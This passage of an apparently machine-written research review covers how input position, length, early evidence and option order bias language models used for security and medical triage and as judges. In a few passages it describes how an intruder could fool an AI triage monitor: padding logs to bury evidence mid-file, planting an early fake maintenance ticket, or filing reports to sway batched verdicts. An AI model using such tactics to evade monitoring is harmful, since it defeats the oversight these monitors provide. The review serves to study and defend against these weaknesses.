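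Recall also fell as the input grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and it rose with the share of harmful sentences. The lowest share in the main experiments was 5 percent, compared with less than 0.4 percent in the case file. The trend suggests that these models would do worse on the case file, although the decline may not continue at the same rate. The models found explicitly harmful sentences more easily than those that only implied something hateful or offensive. Similarly, in a security log, a command that erases an audit trail is easier to notice than a copy to an outside server, which may look like an ordinary backup.

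To test position, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the input at 1,500 tokens, made a quarter of the sentences harmful and put all of those in the first, middle or last third. Llama 3 found the most harmful sentences when they were at the beginning and the fewest when they were at the end. Detection declined steadily instead of following a U-shape, which is nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The answer format may partly explain this, since the models had to list sentence numbers in ascending order, and a list that stops early omits the last ones. In longer inputs, detection was sometimes about as good in the middle as at the beginning. Because the harmful sentences were all in one third of the input, they made up about three quarters of the sentences there, which is very different from a few lines in a long log.

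The researchers compared these results with those from reading one sentence at a time, which removes the effects of position and dilution. The next table gives the miss and false-alarm rates for that method, calculated from the study's figures for recall and the share of sentences flagged.

| Collection | Llama 3: misses / false alarms | Qwen 2.5: misses / false alarms | Mistral: misses / false alarms |
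|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 11% / 60% | 30% / 31% | 10% / 58% |
| Offensive language | 11% / 58% | 23% / 32% | 16% / 46% |
| Toxic comments | 2% / 30% | 6% / 13% | 3% / 30% |

Llama 3 missed only 2 percent of toxic comments when it read them separately, but it also flagged 30 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise nearly 400 false alarms in a case file of about 1,300 sentences, and every file would go to an analyst. Surrounding text helped the models flag fewer comments. When they read comments in lists, the share they flagged was much closer to the true share of toxic comments. Reading a file in pieces could still reduce misses, but the pieces would have to be larger than a sentence, or another step would have to filter the flags.

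### Length and distracting neighbors

Moving evidence to a better position cannot undo all the harm of a long input. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put all the facts of a problem at the beginning, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24 points lower than without the essays.

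The researchers then replaced the distracting essays with blank space and put the facts directly before the question. With 30,000 blank tokens, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. In another version, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, which left the distance between the two as the only difference from the short version. Depending on the task, Llama still lost between 20 and 50 points and Mistral between 8 and 34. Neither distracting content nor a failure to choose the right passage among many can explain these losses.

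Larger models were much less sensitive to length. With 30,000 blank tokens between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* likewise reports that accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 30 documents when the answer stayed in the first one. The accuracy lost to length alone thus seems to depend heavily on the model, and an operator who has to run a small model on local machines should expect a larger loss.

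The content of the surrounding text can matter more than either length or position. Zhang and colleagues found that MiMo-v2-Flash solved every problem placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose, but only 8 percent of those surrounded by worked problems. Distracting text can also lower accuracy when the question is in a good position, such as the end of the input. Three of the models they tested scored 28 to 46 points lower on multiple-choice science questions at the end of an input full of unanswered problems than with no surrounding text.

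Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied systems that search a collection and pass the best matches to a model. For more than 60 percent of the questions, the top ten passages included at least one that was highly distracting. Position had only a marginal effect in this setting, because a favored position gives more weight to any passage placed there, including a misleading one. Arranging the passages to suit a model's preferred positions worked no better than shuffling them. In the case file, a scheduled job that copies the same database to an approved server would be such a distractor. Software that moves every line about database copies to the top would move the lines about this harmless job along with those about the theft.

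### From test scores to triage verdicts

Dilution is the finding most likely to carry over to triage, because Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave their models the same kind of task: a general definition of harm and a long list of mostly harmless items. Their instruction did not name a person or object that would lead the model to the right sentence. Questions such as "Where is Mary?" do, so accuracy on them may overstate how well a model notices an unexpected threat. The position effect probably carries over too, but the weakest position does not. Detection was weakest in the middle for Jev, at the beginning and middle for the three mid-sized open models, and at the end for Llama 3, so operators have to measure it on the model and kind of file they use.

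Triage is also easier than these tests in one way, because a model needs to find only one revealing line to escalate a file. Suppose a model finds any given line 60 percent of the time and a file contains four of them. If the misses were independent, the model would miss all four in only 2.6 percent of files (0.4⁴). But the lines about the copied database are close together, so a bad position affects all of them at once, and the chance of missing them all could be close to 40 percent. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of lines, because one wrongly flagged line can be enough to escalate a harmless file.

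Averages over positions are also misleading when an attacker can influence where the evidence falls. Suppose a model detects 95 percent of attacks when the evidence is in the first or last third of a file, and 80 percent when it is in the middle third. If the evidence is equally likely to fall in each third, the model misses 10 percent of attacks. But an intruder who generates routine activity before and after a theft can keep the revealing lines in the middle, which raises the miss rate for that intruder to 20 percent. The extra activity also dilutes the evidence, which could raise the rate further.

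## How early information fixes the verdict as a case unfolds

In the experiments described so far, the model had its whole input before it answered. When a case unfolds gradually and a system can return a verdict at any point, early information can fix that verdict in three ways. The model may answer before the later evidence arrives. It may see the later evidence but stick to an answer it has already given. Or it may read the complete case before answering and still give too much weight to whatever came first. These problems need different remedies, since an instruction to wait may help a model that answers too early but not one that misjudges the complete case.

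The experiments that help distinguish these possibilities come from medicine, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to security alerts or reported posts.

### Verdicts at five points in a conversation

Srirag and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, tested six models on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. Software generated 425 of the conversations from real emergency department records, and two experienced clinicians wrote another 50, although the study's charts give 40 for the clinician-written set. A simulated conversation has about 20 turns. The models assigned a level on the five-point Emergency Severity Index after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the remaining turns. Each request contained the rules of the index and the conversation up to that point, but none of the model's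 earlier verdicts, so the model had no previous answer to stick to. For comparison, the models also rated the same patients from the full hospital record, which has separate fields for complaint, symptoms and vital signs.

The study scores verdicts with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on an ordered scale. It penalizes each verdict by the square of its distance from the correct level, so an error of two levels costs four times as much as an error of one. It then compares the average penalty with the one expected by chance, meaning the average if the same verdicts went to the patients at random:

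kappa = 1 − (observed penalty) / (penalty expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose five patients belong in levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model puts them in 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. The squared errors are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4, which average 1.2. Assigning those five verdicts at random would give an average of 2.4, so kappa is 1 − 1.2/2.4, or 0.5. The model gets this moderate score without using level 1, the most urgent. The penalty is also the same for rating a level-1 patient 2 as for rating a level-2 patient 1, although the first error is far more dangerous.

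The models behaved much like the example. Their verdicts clustered at levels 2 and 3, and at every checkpoint every model underestimated the urgency of some of the most urgent patients. The table shows kappa for the simulated conversations.

| Model | Full record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
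| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |

More evidence after the first four turns did not improve the verdicts. The two Qwen models got clearly worse, by 0.07 and 0.10, and the changes in the other four models were too small to distinguish from zero. On the clinician-written conversations, scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.64 after four turns and from 0.48 to 0.63 at the end. No model's score changed clearly on these conversations, but there were so few of them that the margins of error were very wide.

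The drop from the full record to the whole conversation is larger, between 0.17 and 0.36. It is weak evidence about the effect of early information, because the model has every turn by the last checkpoint. The record and the conversation also differ in format, and the software that wrote the conversations may have left out or blurred some details.

### Does the opening complaint act as an anchor?

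Srirag and colleagues attribute the plateau to anchoring on the chief complaint. Anchoring means giving too much weight to an initial value or impression and adjusting too little afterwards. If a model anchors on the complaint because it comes first, moving the complaint should change the verdict.

The researchers altered the simulated conversations in six ways. They shuffled the pairs of turns, deleted the first four turns, or moved those four turns to the end. In the other three versions, they deleted the next quarter of the conversation, the quarter after that, or both quarters. Each model then rated the altered conversations at the same five checkpoints.

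Once the models had read everything, neither moving the complaint to the end nor shuffling the turns made a clear difference. With the complaint at the end, all six scores were within 0.04 of the original, and the margin of error for every difference included zero. The content of the complaint therefore seems to matter more than its early position, though the models could partly do without the content too. When the complaint was deleted, three models' final scores fell by between 0.04 and 0.09, and the other three showed no clear loss. Deleting either or both of the later stretches also left the final scores about the same.

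The models did roughly as well with the complaint alone as with the whole conversation, and often nearly as well with everything except the complaint. This is likely because the parts of a conversation contain overlapping information. When asked to guess the complaint from the remaining turns, models came fairly close to its meaning.

Shuffling lowered the scores at the first checkpoint by between 0.09 and 0.25, but it also changed which turns the model had seen by then. Srirag and colleagues take the drop as further evidence that the opening fixes the decision. However, a model that has not yet seen the turn about chest pain will do worse than one that has, however much weight it gives to early turns. The drop shrank as the model saw more turns and was no longer clear once both versions contained the same ones.

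"Anchoring" is a poor name for most of what the study found, because the models failed to turn additional evidence into better verdicts about equally in every order tested. However, on the clinician-written conversations, GPT-5.5's score fell by 0.09 at the last checkpoint after shuffling, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero. More importantly, kappa summarizes all patients together, so individual verdicts could change in both directions without changing the score. In the invented example, reversing the evidence changed 60 verdicts but not the miss rate. The study reports a score for each order but not how often individual verdicts flipped between orders.

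### More evidence, more confidence

For the four open models, Srirag and colleagues also measured how the probability of the correct level changed during the conversation. They report surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a higher number means the model gave the correct level a lower probability. A model that gave all five levels equal probability would have a surprisal of 1.61.

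On the simulated conversations, all four started above that and rose further. Average surprisal went from 2.22 to 2.96 in Qwen-3.5-9B and from 8.45 to 10.27 in Gemma-4-31B, where the typical probability fell from 1 in 4,700 to about 1 in 29,000. Yet Gemma-4-31B had the highest kappa of the six models at every checkpoint. A model can get many cases right and still have a very high average surprisal if it is almost certain of its wrong answers, because those errors dominate the average. Gemma-4-31B's kappa hardly moved while its surprisal rose, so the extra turns probably made it surer of its verdicts without making them more accurate.

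Srirag and colleagues interpret the rise in surprisal as a failure to integrate the evidence. This interpretation is reasonable, but the figures also show that these probabilities, like Jev's, are too overconfident to compare directly with an escalation threshold. In Gemma-4-E4B, however, surprisal fell from 4.64 to 4.04 on the clinician-written conversations.

The turns after the complaint did contain useful signs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were asked to search them for red flags, such as dangerous vital signs or a suspected stroke. In the simulated conversations, they agreed on an average of 3.8 for the most urgent patients and 1.8 for the least urgent. Finding warning signs is evidently a separate ability from assigning the right triage level.

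The researchers tried three common remedies: switching on the models' built-in reasoning, telling them to list the clinical variables and plan before answering, and taking a majority vote over five sampled answers. At the end of the simulated conversations, all six models still scored highest with the plain prompt. Reasoning lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.10, and voting lowered it by anything from almost nothing to 0.18. Voting across different models did not look promising either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Their average agreement with one another was 0.71 to 0.73, well above their agreement with the correct levels.

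### Three clinicians and the same conversations

In a further experiment, a reader could commit to a level at each checkpoint or wait for more of the conversation. Three clinicians and all six models did this with 50 of the simulated conversations. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215, while the two smallest models scored close to zero. (The study's abstract gives the clinicians' range as 0.887 to 0.929, which leaves out the highest of the three scores.)

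The clinicians tended to wait for later checkpoints. Across all 425 conversations, the models had committed to a level by the halfway checkpoint in 68 to 89 percent of cases. Gemma-4-E4B committed after the first four turns in 38.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.8 percent.

Early commitment cannot explain most of the gap, though, because even when the models had to read all 425 conversations to the end, the best of them reached only 0.46. Missing information is also an unlikely cause, since people could recover the correct levels almost perfectly from these conversations. The conversation format, or how the models handled it, better explains why the models scored lower than they did with the full record.

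The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. All three clinicians co-authored the study and had between three months and two years of emergency department experience, although they did not see the correct levels or the models' verdicts. Software also built the conversations from records with known levels, so they may be tidier than real ones, in which patients digress, forget things and contradict themselves.

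### Sticking to an early answer

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, ran an experiment in which models could see and revise their earlier answers. They split 1,035 medical exam cases into an average of about nine pieces each and revealed them one at a time to 11 models. In one version, they gave the question and its answer options first and told the model to wait until it had enough information. In the other, the question came only at the end.

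The models often answered before receiving all the case information. Fang and colleagues report that more than 55 percent of answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model specialized for medicine, answered 99.9 percent of cases after receiving only the question and the options, compared with 5.9 percent for GPT-5-mini.

However, a model can still change its early answer. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 600 cases from the largest collection for the six models that almost always answered.

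| Model | First answer, question first | Final answer, question first | Answer, question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| o4-mini | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |
| Med42-v2-8B | 38.7 | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

In the last two columns the model has all the evidence, but only in the middle one has it usually committed to an answer before seeing all of it. This made little difference for the first three models. GPT-5-mini corrected a wrong first answer in 20 percent of cases and abandoned a right one in 1.7 percent. The other three models did 10 to 14 points worse when the question came first, as you would expect if they stuck to early answers. Some of that loss may be due to the question's position, since moving a question away from the end of the input can lower accuracy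 by itself.

For the stronger models, then, an early mistake causes most of its harm when a person or program acts on it. This is normal in triage. Once a program has closed an alert, nobody asks the model to reassess it when the next log arrives.

Fang and colleagues also looked for the kind of evidence that triggers an early answer. In 249 cases that included laboratory results, they moved those results to the second, fifth or tenth of ten turns. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the results in 75 percent of cases when they came second, 14 percent when they came fifth and 8 percent when they came last. Part of that decline occurred because the model had often already answered by the fifth turn. Still, the results clearly prompted answers, both right and wrong.

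The position of the tempting laboratory results hardly affected how often the first answer was right. GPT-5-mini's first-answer accuracy was 76.8, 77.6 and 77.1 percent for the three positions. According to the study's abstract, holding such evidence back prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3 percent, but that figure matches the effect of moving the question. With the laboratory results last in both cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 69.1 percent of first answers right when the question came first and 92.4 percent when it came at the end. Moving the results changed its first-answer accuracy by at most 6.5 points, and accuracy was lowest when they came last.

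The effects may be larger for some kinds of disease. In dermatology, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 55 percent of the time when laboratory results came early and 91 percent when they came late. But that is a difference of four cases out of eleven, and in obstetrics and gynecology accuracy fell from 65 to 48 percent when the results came late.

### Closing the case too soon

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 observations each. After each observation, the model had to either wait or submit one of ten diagnoses, and submitting ended the case. Three other models marked the earliest point at which the evidence singled out the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

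Among the nine models tested, Qwen3-8B submitted before that point in 99.1 percent of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 24.6 percent. Extended reasoning raised early submissions to between 94 and 99.7 percent in all seven models tested with it, and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered from 70.5 to 28.5 percent. Srirag and colleagues also found that reasoning about partial evidence did not help, although their models had to answer at every checkpoint.

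Feng and colleagues then blocked every submission until the evidence was sufficient. Among the cases that a model had answered too early, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 points. Much of that gain comes from having more facts, but it shows that the models could often use those facts once they received them. An early verdict works like truncation that keeps only the beginning of the file, except that the model's answer sets the cutoff. The block is not a practical remedy because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient.

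Telling every model to wait longer before submitting would also be a mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted too early in only 11.3 percent of cases, but it reached the end of 59.8 percent without submitting anything. In an emergency department, patients are left waiting until their triage level is decided. Feng and colleagues had more success with a system in which one request proposes a diagnosis and a second must accept it, quoting the supporting evidence exactly, before it is submitted. Both requests can use reference notes about easily confused diseases. With this system, Claude Opus 4.8 left 8.4 percent of cases unanswered, and its overall accuracy rose from 34.2 to 85.3 percent.

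### The same facts in a different order

In the same study, Feng and colleagues tested arrival order more directly by shuffling the observations that came before the point of sufficiency and leaving everything from that point on in place. Both versions of a case therefore contained the same facts by the time the correct diagnosis was clear. Depending on the model, 29 to 53 percent of comparisons produced either two different diagnoses or an answer in only one version.

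Most of this effect probably comes from when the model submits its answer. If it submits after five observations, shuffling changes which five it has seen, and the rest have no effect on the answer. When the model reached the point of sufficiency in both versions, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities in each, but a substantial share of the outcomes still differed.

That remainder looks like a true order effect, but some of it may be general instability. In another test, the researchers inserted either a repeated observation or irrelevant text into a case. Neither added diagnostic information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4 percent of comparisons. The two-step system reduced the share of outcomes affected by order from 44.5 to 2.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 37.4 to 1.8 percent for Qwen3.8-27B.

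*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) reports what looks like an even stronger effect of order. For each of 100 cases, a model that had seen all the evidence, but not the diagnosis, picked the six most useful facts and ranked them. In a separate request, a model then diagnosed the case from the most useful fact alone, then from the top two, and so on up to all six. The detailed methods name DeepSeek V3.2 as the model that made the diagnoses, but the main text names GPT-5.5. The score was 70.3 percent with the most useful facts first and 44.3 percent with the order reversed.

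The 26-point gap could arise without primacy bias, because the score is an average over all six stages and the two orders contain the same facts only at the last. For example, an unbiased reader who gets a case right as soon as the most useful fact is available, and never before, would be right at all six stages if that fact came first, scoring 100 percent, but only at the sixth if it came last, scoring 17 percent. The score would drop by 83 points even though order has no effect on how this reader weighs evidence.

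Ling concludes more cautiously that the order determines how early the diagnostic value becomes available. A nurse who asks about chest pain before allergies will be right sooner, whatever the reader's biases. Accuracy after all six facts would show whether order also matters once the evidence is complete, but Ling doesn't report it separately for the reversed order. The average is still a sensible measure for a system that may have to act at any moment.

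Another of Ling's experiments comes closer to testing whether late evidence counts for less. In 33 cases that the model had diagnosed wrongly, Ling added the most useful missing fact after 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 requests for information. The model then diagnosed 48.5 percent of cases correctly when the fact was added after 1 request and 42.4 percent when it was added after 12. The benefit over adding an unimportant fact from the same case was 9 points larger at the earliest point than at the latest, but the margin of error ran from −3 to +21. Late evidence worked about as well as early evidence, as far as so few cases can show. But the added fact always came last in the prompt, which may have made it easier to use.

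Each diagnosis in Ling's study came from a new request that did not include the earlier diagnoses. Even so, when a new fact arrived after a wrong diagnosis, the next diagnosis was also wrong in 272 of 330 instances. Often the new fact was not very informative, and sometimes the model failed to use an informative one. Persistent errors alone are therefore weak evidence that a model is sticking to its first answer.

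The model's choice of questions reduced its accuracy more than any reluctance to revise. After three requests of its own choosing, it was right in 33.1 percent of 181 cases, compared with 73.5 percent when it received the three facts ranked most useful in hindsight. A quarter of its requests returned information it already had, and in 65 percent of cases it had not found the most useful fact after six requests. A security investigator who never checks whether the administration page is open makes the same mistake, and reordering the finished file cannot help because the decisive record is missing from it.

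### Early evidence from an opponent

An opponent who controls some of the early evidence can more easily exploit a model's tendency to stop too soon. In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues inserted a misleading observation that pointed either weakly or strongly toward a particular wrong diagnosis. When inserted early, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one, and the additional belief in the wrong diagnosis persisted after all the genuine evidence had arrived. Misleading observations also shifted the models toward the wrong answer when inserted after the evidence was already sufficient, so waiting is only a partial defense.

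An intruder could do something similar by filing a help-desk ticket about a planned database migration a few days before copying the customer database. A model that reads the ticket early may mistake the copying for routine maintenance. If it closes the case because of the ticket, it won't read the later log lines that show where the data went and who erased the trace.

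## How the order of candidates, options and criteria changes a choice

So far the model has judged one case at a time, but triage also involves comparisons. A team with one free analyst has to decide which of two reports is more serious, and a prompt that asks for a category makes the model choose from a list. The order of the options can affect both kinds of choice. Most of the research concerns "LLM judges", language models that compare or grade text, usually text written by other models. The measurements therefore mainly show how order affects judgments of quality, not danger.

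### Swapping two candidates

A simple test for order effects is to ask a model for the same comparison twice, with the candidates in opposite orders. For example, the model could compare report X, about the copied database, with report Y, about a burst of failed logins, and then Y with X.

| Choice with X listed first | Choice with Y listed first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Consistent |
| Y | Y | Consistent |
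| Tie | Tie | Consistent |
| X | Y | Flip toward the first slot |
| Y | X | Flip toward the second slot |

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use "position consistency" for the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. It equals one minus the flip rate when the model has to pick a winner. If ties are allowed, a pair also counts as inconsistent when the model picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.

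A second measure, preference fairness, shows whether the flips lean toward one slot. If *f* pairs out of *n* flip toward the first slot and *s* toward the second, their formula simplifies to

preference fairness = (*s* − *f*) / *n*.

Preference fairness runs from −1, when every pair flips toward the first slot, to 1, when every pair flips toward the second. If 15 of 100 pairs flip toward the first slot and 5 toward the second, position consistency is 0.80 and preference fairness is −0.10. If 10 flip each way, preference fairness is 0, the ideal score, but 20 choices still depend on the order.

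Shi and colleagues tested 15 language model judges in more than 150,000 comparisons. On general questions, the judges picked the same response in both orders for 57 to 82 percent of pairs. On software development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku did so for only 23 percent, and when its choice changed, it nearly always favored the response shown second. Random variation cannot explain this, because the strongest judges gave the same verdict more than 95 percent of the time when the researchers repeated an identical prompt.

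Adding a third candidate lowered consistency from 82 to 67 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 70 to 34 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of that drop is expected by chance, since a judge choosing at random would be consistent for half of all pairs but only one in nine triples.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still flip. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where four judges had to pick a winner, the flip rate ranged from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Jev flipped much less often in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), at rates of 8.8 and 8.5 percent in two political science studies. It picked the same winner in 98.6 percent of identical repeated requests, so most of those flips came from the order. The flips favored the second slot in one study and barely favored either slot in the other.

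Some studies report only a judge's overall lean toward one slot. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often each of 21 judges chose the first slot, and found that the rates differed from 50% by between 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. As with preference fairness, a small gap does not prove that a judge is consistent. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's preference, the model leaned almost entirely toward the second slot, choosing it in both orders in 794 cases and the first slot in both orders in one.

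### Why close calls flip

In April, Lech Mazur (2026) released a benchmark that measures how often language models change their choice between two stories when the order is reversed. According to *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on the prompts and raw answers in Mazur's public repository, 27 models compared 193 pairs, each made up of two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model switched its choice in 45 percent of the pairs for which it named a winner both times, and GPT-5.4 switched in 66 percent. On average, the models picked the story they saw first 63 percent of the time.

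When candidates are nearly identical, even a small preference for one slot can produce a high flip rate. Suppose a model scores report X as more serious than report Y by an amount *d*, and adds a bonus *b* to whichever report comes first. X then leads by *d* + *b* when it is listed first and by *d* − *b* when it is listed second. The choice flips whenever *b* is larger than *d*, so a small bonus will flip most pairs if most of the differences are even smaller.

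A judge that chose by coin toss would flip in half the pairs, so the median model was not far from guessing. GPT-5.4's flip rate is well above 50 percent, which only a real preference for one position can produce. A low flip rate can mislead because it covers only decisive pairs, those in which the model named a winner in both orders. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro flipped in 20 percent of its decisive pairs, but only 55 percent of all its pairs were decisive.

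Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, tested the effect of uncertainty more directly. They gave five models about 7,600 questions in Italian, each with one right and one wrong answer. When the models also had the passage containing the answer, swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by about 2 points or less for four of the five. Without the passage, Gemini 1.5 scored 76.5 percent when the right answer came first and 61.2 percent when it came second. Gemini 2 was more accurate when the right answer came second, scoring 76.2 percent compared with 69.3 percent when it came first. In a third version, both answers were nonsense, and Gemma-3-12B picked the second one 59 percent of the time in either order.

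Order biased the models far more when they had to pick the more persuasive of two Reddit replies without seeing the original post. Gemma-3-12B was right in 30 percent of cases when the more persuasive reply came first and in 82 percent when it came second, and the other four models also favored the second reply. Labruna and colleagues conclude that the bias grows "exponentially" with uncertainty. Three levels of uncertainty are too few to establish an exponential curve, but the bias clearly increases with uncertainty.

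Shi and colleagues also report that judges are more consistent when the candidates differ more in quality. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they estimate the quality gap from the judges' own choices and count every flip as a tie, so a candidate whose comparisons often flip will appear to have a small quality gap, whatever its real quality. Labruna and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling how much information the models received.

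However, a choice can also flip when one option is clearly better. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original research design with a version that contained a planted flaw, and they often chose the sound design in one order but not the other. Another model checked the explanations for the correct choices. Among the more capable models, more than 86 percent of those explanations identified the flaw. A flip between two security reports may likewise mean that the model noticed the decisive detail in only one order. Treating the reports as equally serious would then ignore that detail.

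### Shuffled answer options

A model that assigns a category also chooses from a list. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, rearranged the answer options in 4,183 medical exam questions and gave the questions to the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Change to the options | Accuracy | Flip rate |
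|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | n/a |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Every option moved by one place | 20.2% | 72.9% |
| Every option moved by two places | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Wrong options exchanged, right one left in place | 47.6% | 36.1% |

The average flip rate is 59.1 percent, but the study's figures are inconsistent. According to its text, exchanging the wrong options lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, but its table shows no change. More seriously, the model scored only 20 to 27 percent in this experiment, while in a second experiment on 1,000 questions the same model averaged 45.1 percent across four different orders, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. These results are hard to reconcile. The first experiment may have been scored using the right option's old letter after that option had moved. If so, the flip rates may be wrong as well.

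The second experiment tested a remedy called permutation voting. The model answered each question with the options in four different orders, software translated each letter back to the option it stood for, and the most common choice became the final answer. This raised accuracy to 49.0 percent, about 4 points above the single-order average. But the original order had scored 47.6 percent on the full set of questions, so an operator already using a good order might gain very little.

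Agreement among the four orders, averaged over questions, was 70 percent. This is not the share of questions on which all four orders agreed. If agreement means the share of orders that gave the most common answer, the average and its spread imply that any two orders disagreed on roughly half of the questions. MedGemma would then be highly sensitive to order even if the figures in the table are wrong.

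Reading the probabilities that the model assigned to the four letters, instead of letting it write an answer, was more accurate than voting, at 51.8 percent, and needed only one request per question. It also spread the model's choices much more evenly over the letters, although that alone does not show that individual answers stopped flipping. Worked examples made the choices less even. With three of them in the prompt, the model answered "A" 76 percent of the time, although A was right for only 32 percent of the questions.

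Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, argues that a single shuffle cannot distinguish a preference for a position from noise, and offers a tool that runs every order. Four options have 24 orders, which is practical to run in a test but rarely in daily operation.

### Severity levels and criteria

A severity scale is also a list of options. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade texts on a five-level scale and rotated the order in which the prompt described the levels. Without position bias, models would choose the level in each position 20 percent of the time. On summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the level listed last 31.4 percent of the time and the one listed first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last, 27.8 percent to 16.8 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B was close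 to even.

Prompts for emergency triage usually have to list the levels of the Emergency Severity Index, and the natural order starts with the most urgent. The study did not test this scale, but if the same preferences appeared there, GPT-OSS-20B would rate patients as too urgent and Gemma-3-27B as not urgent enough.

The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence and relevance. Xu and colleagues found a clear effect in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion, and moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging several criteria in one request, rather than separately, reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings.

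Small shifts in scores can change which case ranks first. When Xu and colleagues averaged scores over ten orders of the levels instead of using only the standard order, the top-ranked of four candidates changed for 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Some of these changes probably come from breaking ties, since a single order gives whole-number scores that several candidates can share, while averaging produces fractions.

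Judgments of unclear cases again change most easily. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by Padolsey, describes tests of models from early 2025 at the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. Some models changed their classification of the same ambiguous item almost every time the category order or the prompt template changed. Padolsey does not separate the effect of category order from that of the template.

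### Several cases in one prompt

Operators can save money by putting many alerts or posts in one prompt and asking for a verdict on each, but each verdict may then depend on the other cases. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three models accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that followed an acceptance. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

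Part of that 6.4-point gap would appear even if the previous verdict had no influence. If a judge always accepts the same 21 of 30 proposals, 20 of the remaining 29 are acceptable after an acceptance and 21 after a rejection. The acceptance rates would then be 69.0 and 72.4 percent, a gap of 3.4 points. The margin of error puts the measured gap between 3.9 and 8.9 points, so the previous verdict probably has some influence, but it may be only half as large as the measured gap suggests. In a queue of alerts, this influence would make the model slightly less likely to escalate a case right after escalating another.

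Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, separated the effects of a case's position in the batch, the order of the other cases, and the choice of those other cases. The first two caused most of the variation. The choice of other cases accounted for only 11 to 22 percent, but shuffling a batch cannot remove that part because the same cases are still in the prompt. A majority vote over nine orders still left 52 to 60 percent of the flips.

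A small component can still cause many flips because flips do not shrink in proportion to the variance. A verdict flips when a shift carries the case across the threshold, and the number of cases close enough to cross grows with the typical size of the shift, which is the square root of its variance. If nine orders cut everything except the neighbors' part to one ninth, between 21 and 31 percent of the variance would remain. The square roots of those shares are 46 and 55 percent, close to the measured result.

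When a model judges a batch of cases in one prompt, the text of the neighboring cases and its own earlier verdicts both influence its later verdicts. Someone who files many reports could therefore affect the verdicts on other people's reports in the same batch. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous cases one per prompt. The provider can store the processed instructions and reuse them for each case, which recovers most of the savings from batching.

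Building a ranked queue from pairwise comparisons of cases avoids large batches, but the bias in each comparison carries over into the queue. Padolsey found that a ranking of haiku changed substantially when only the comparison template changed.

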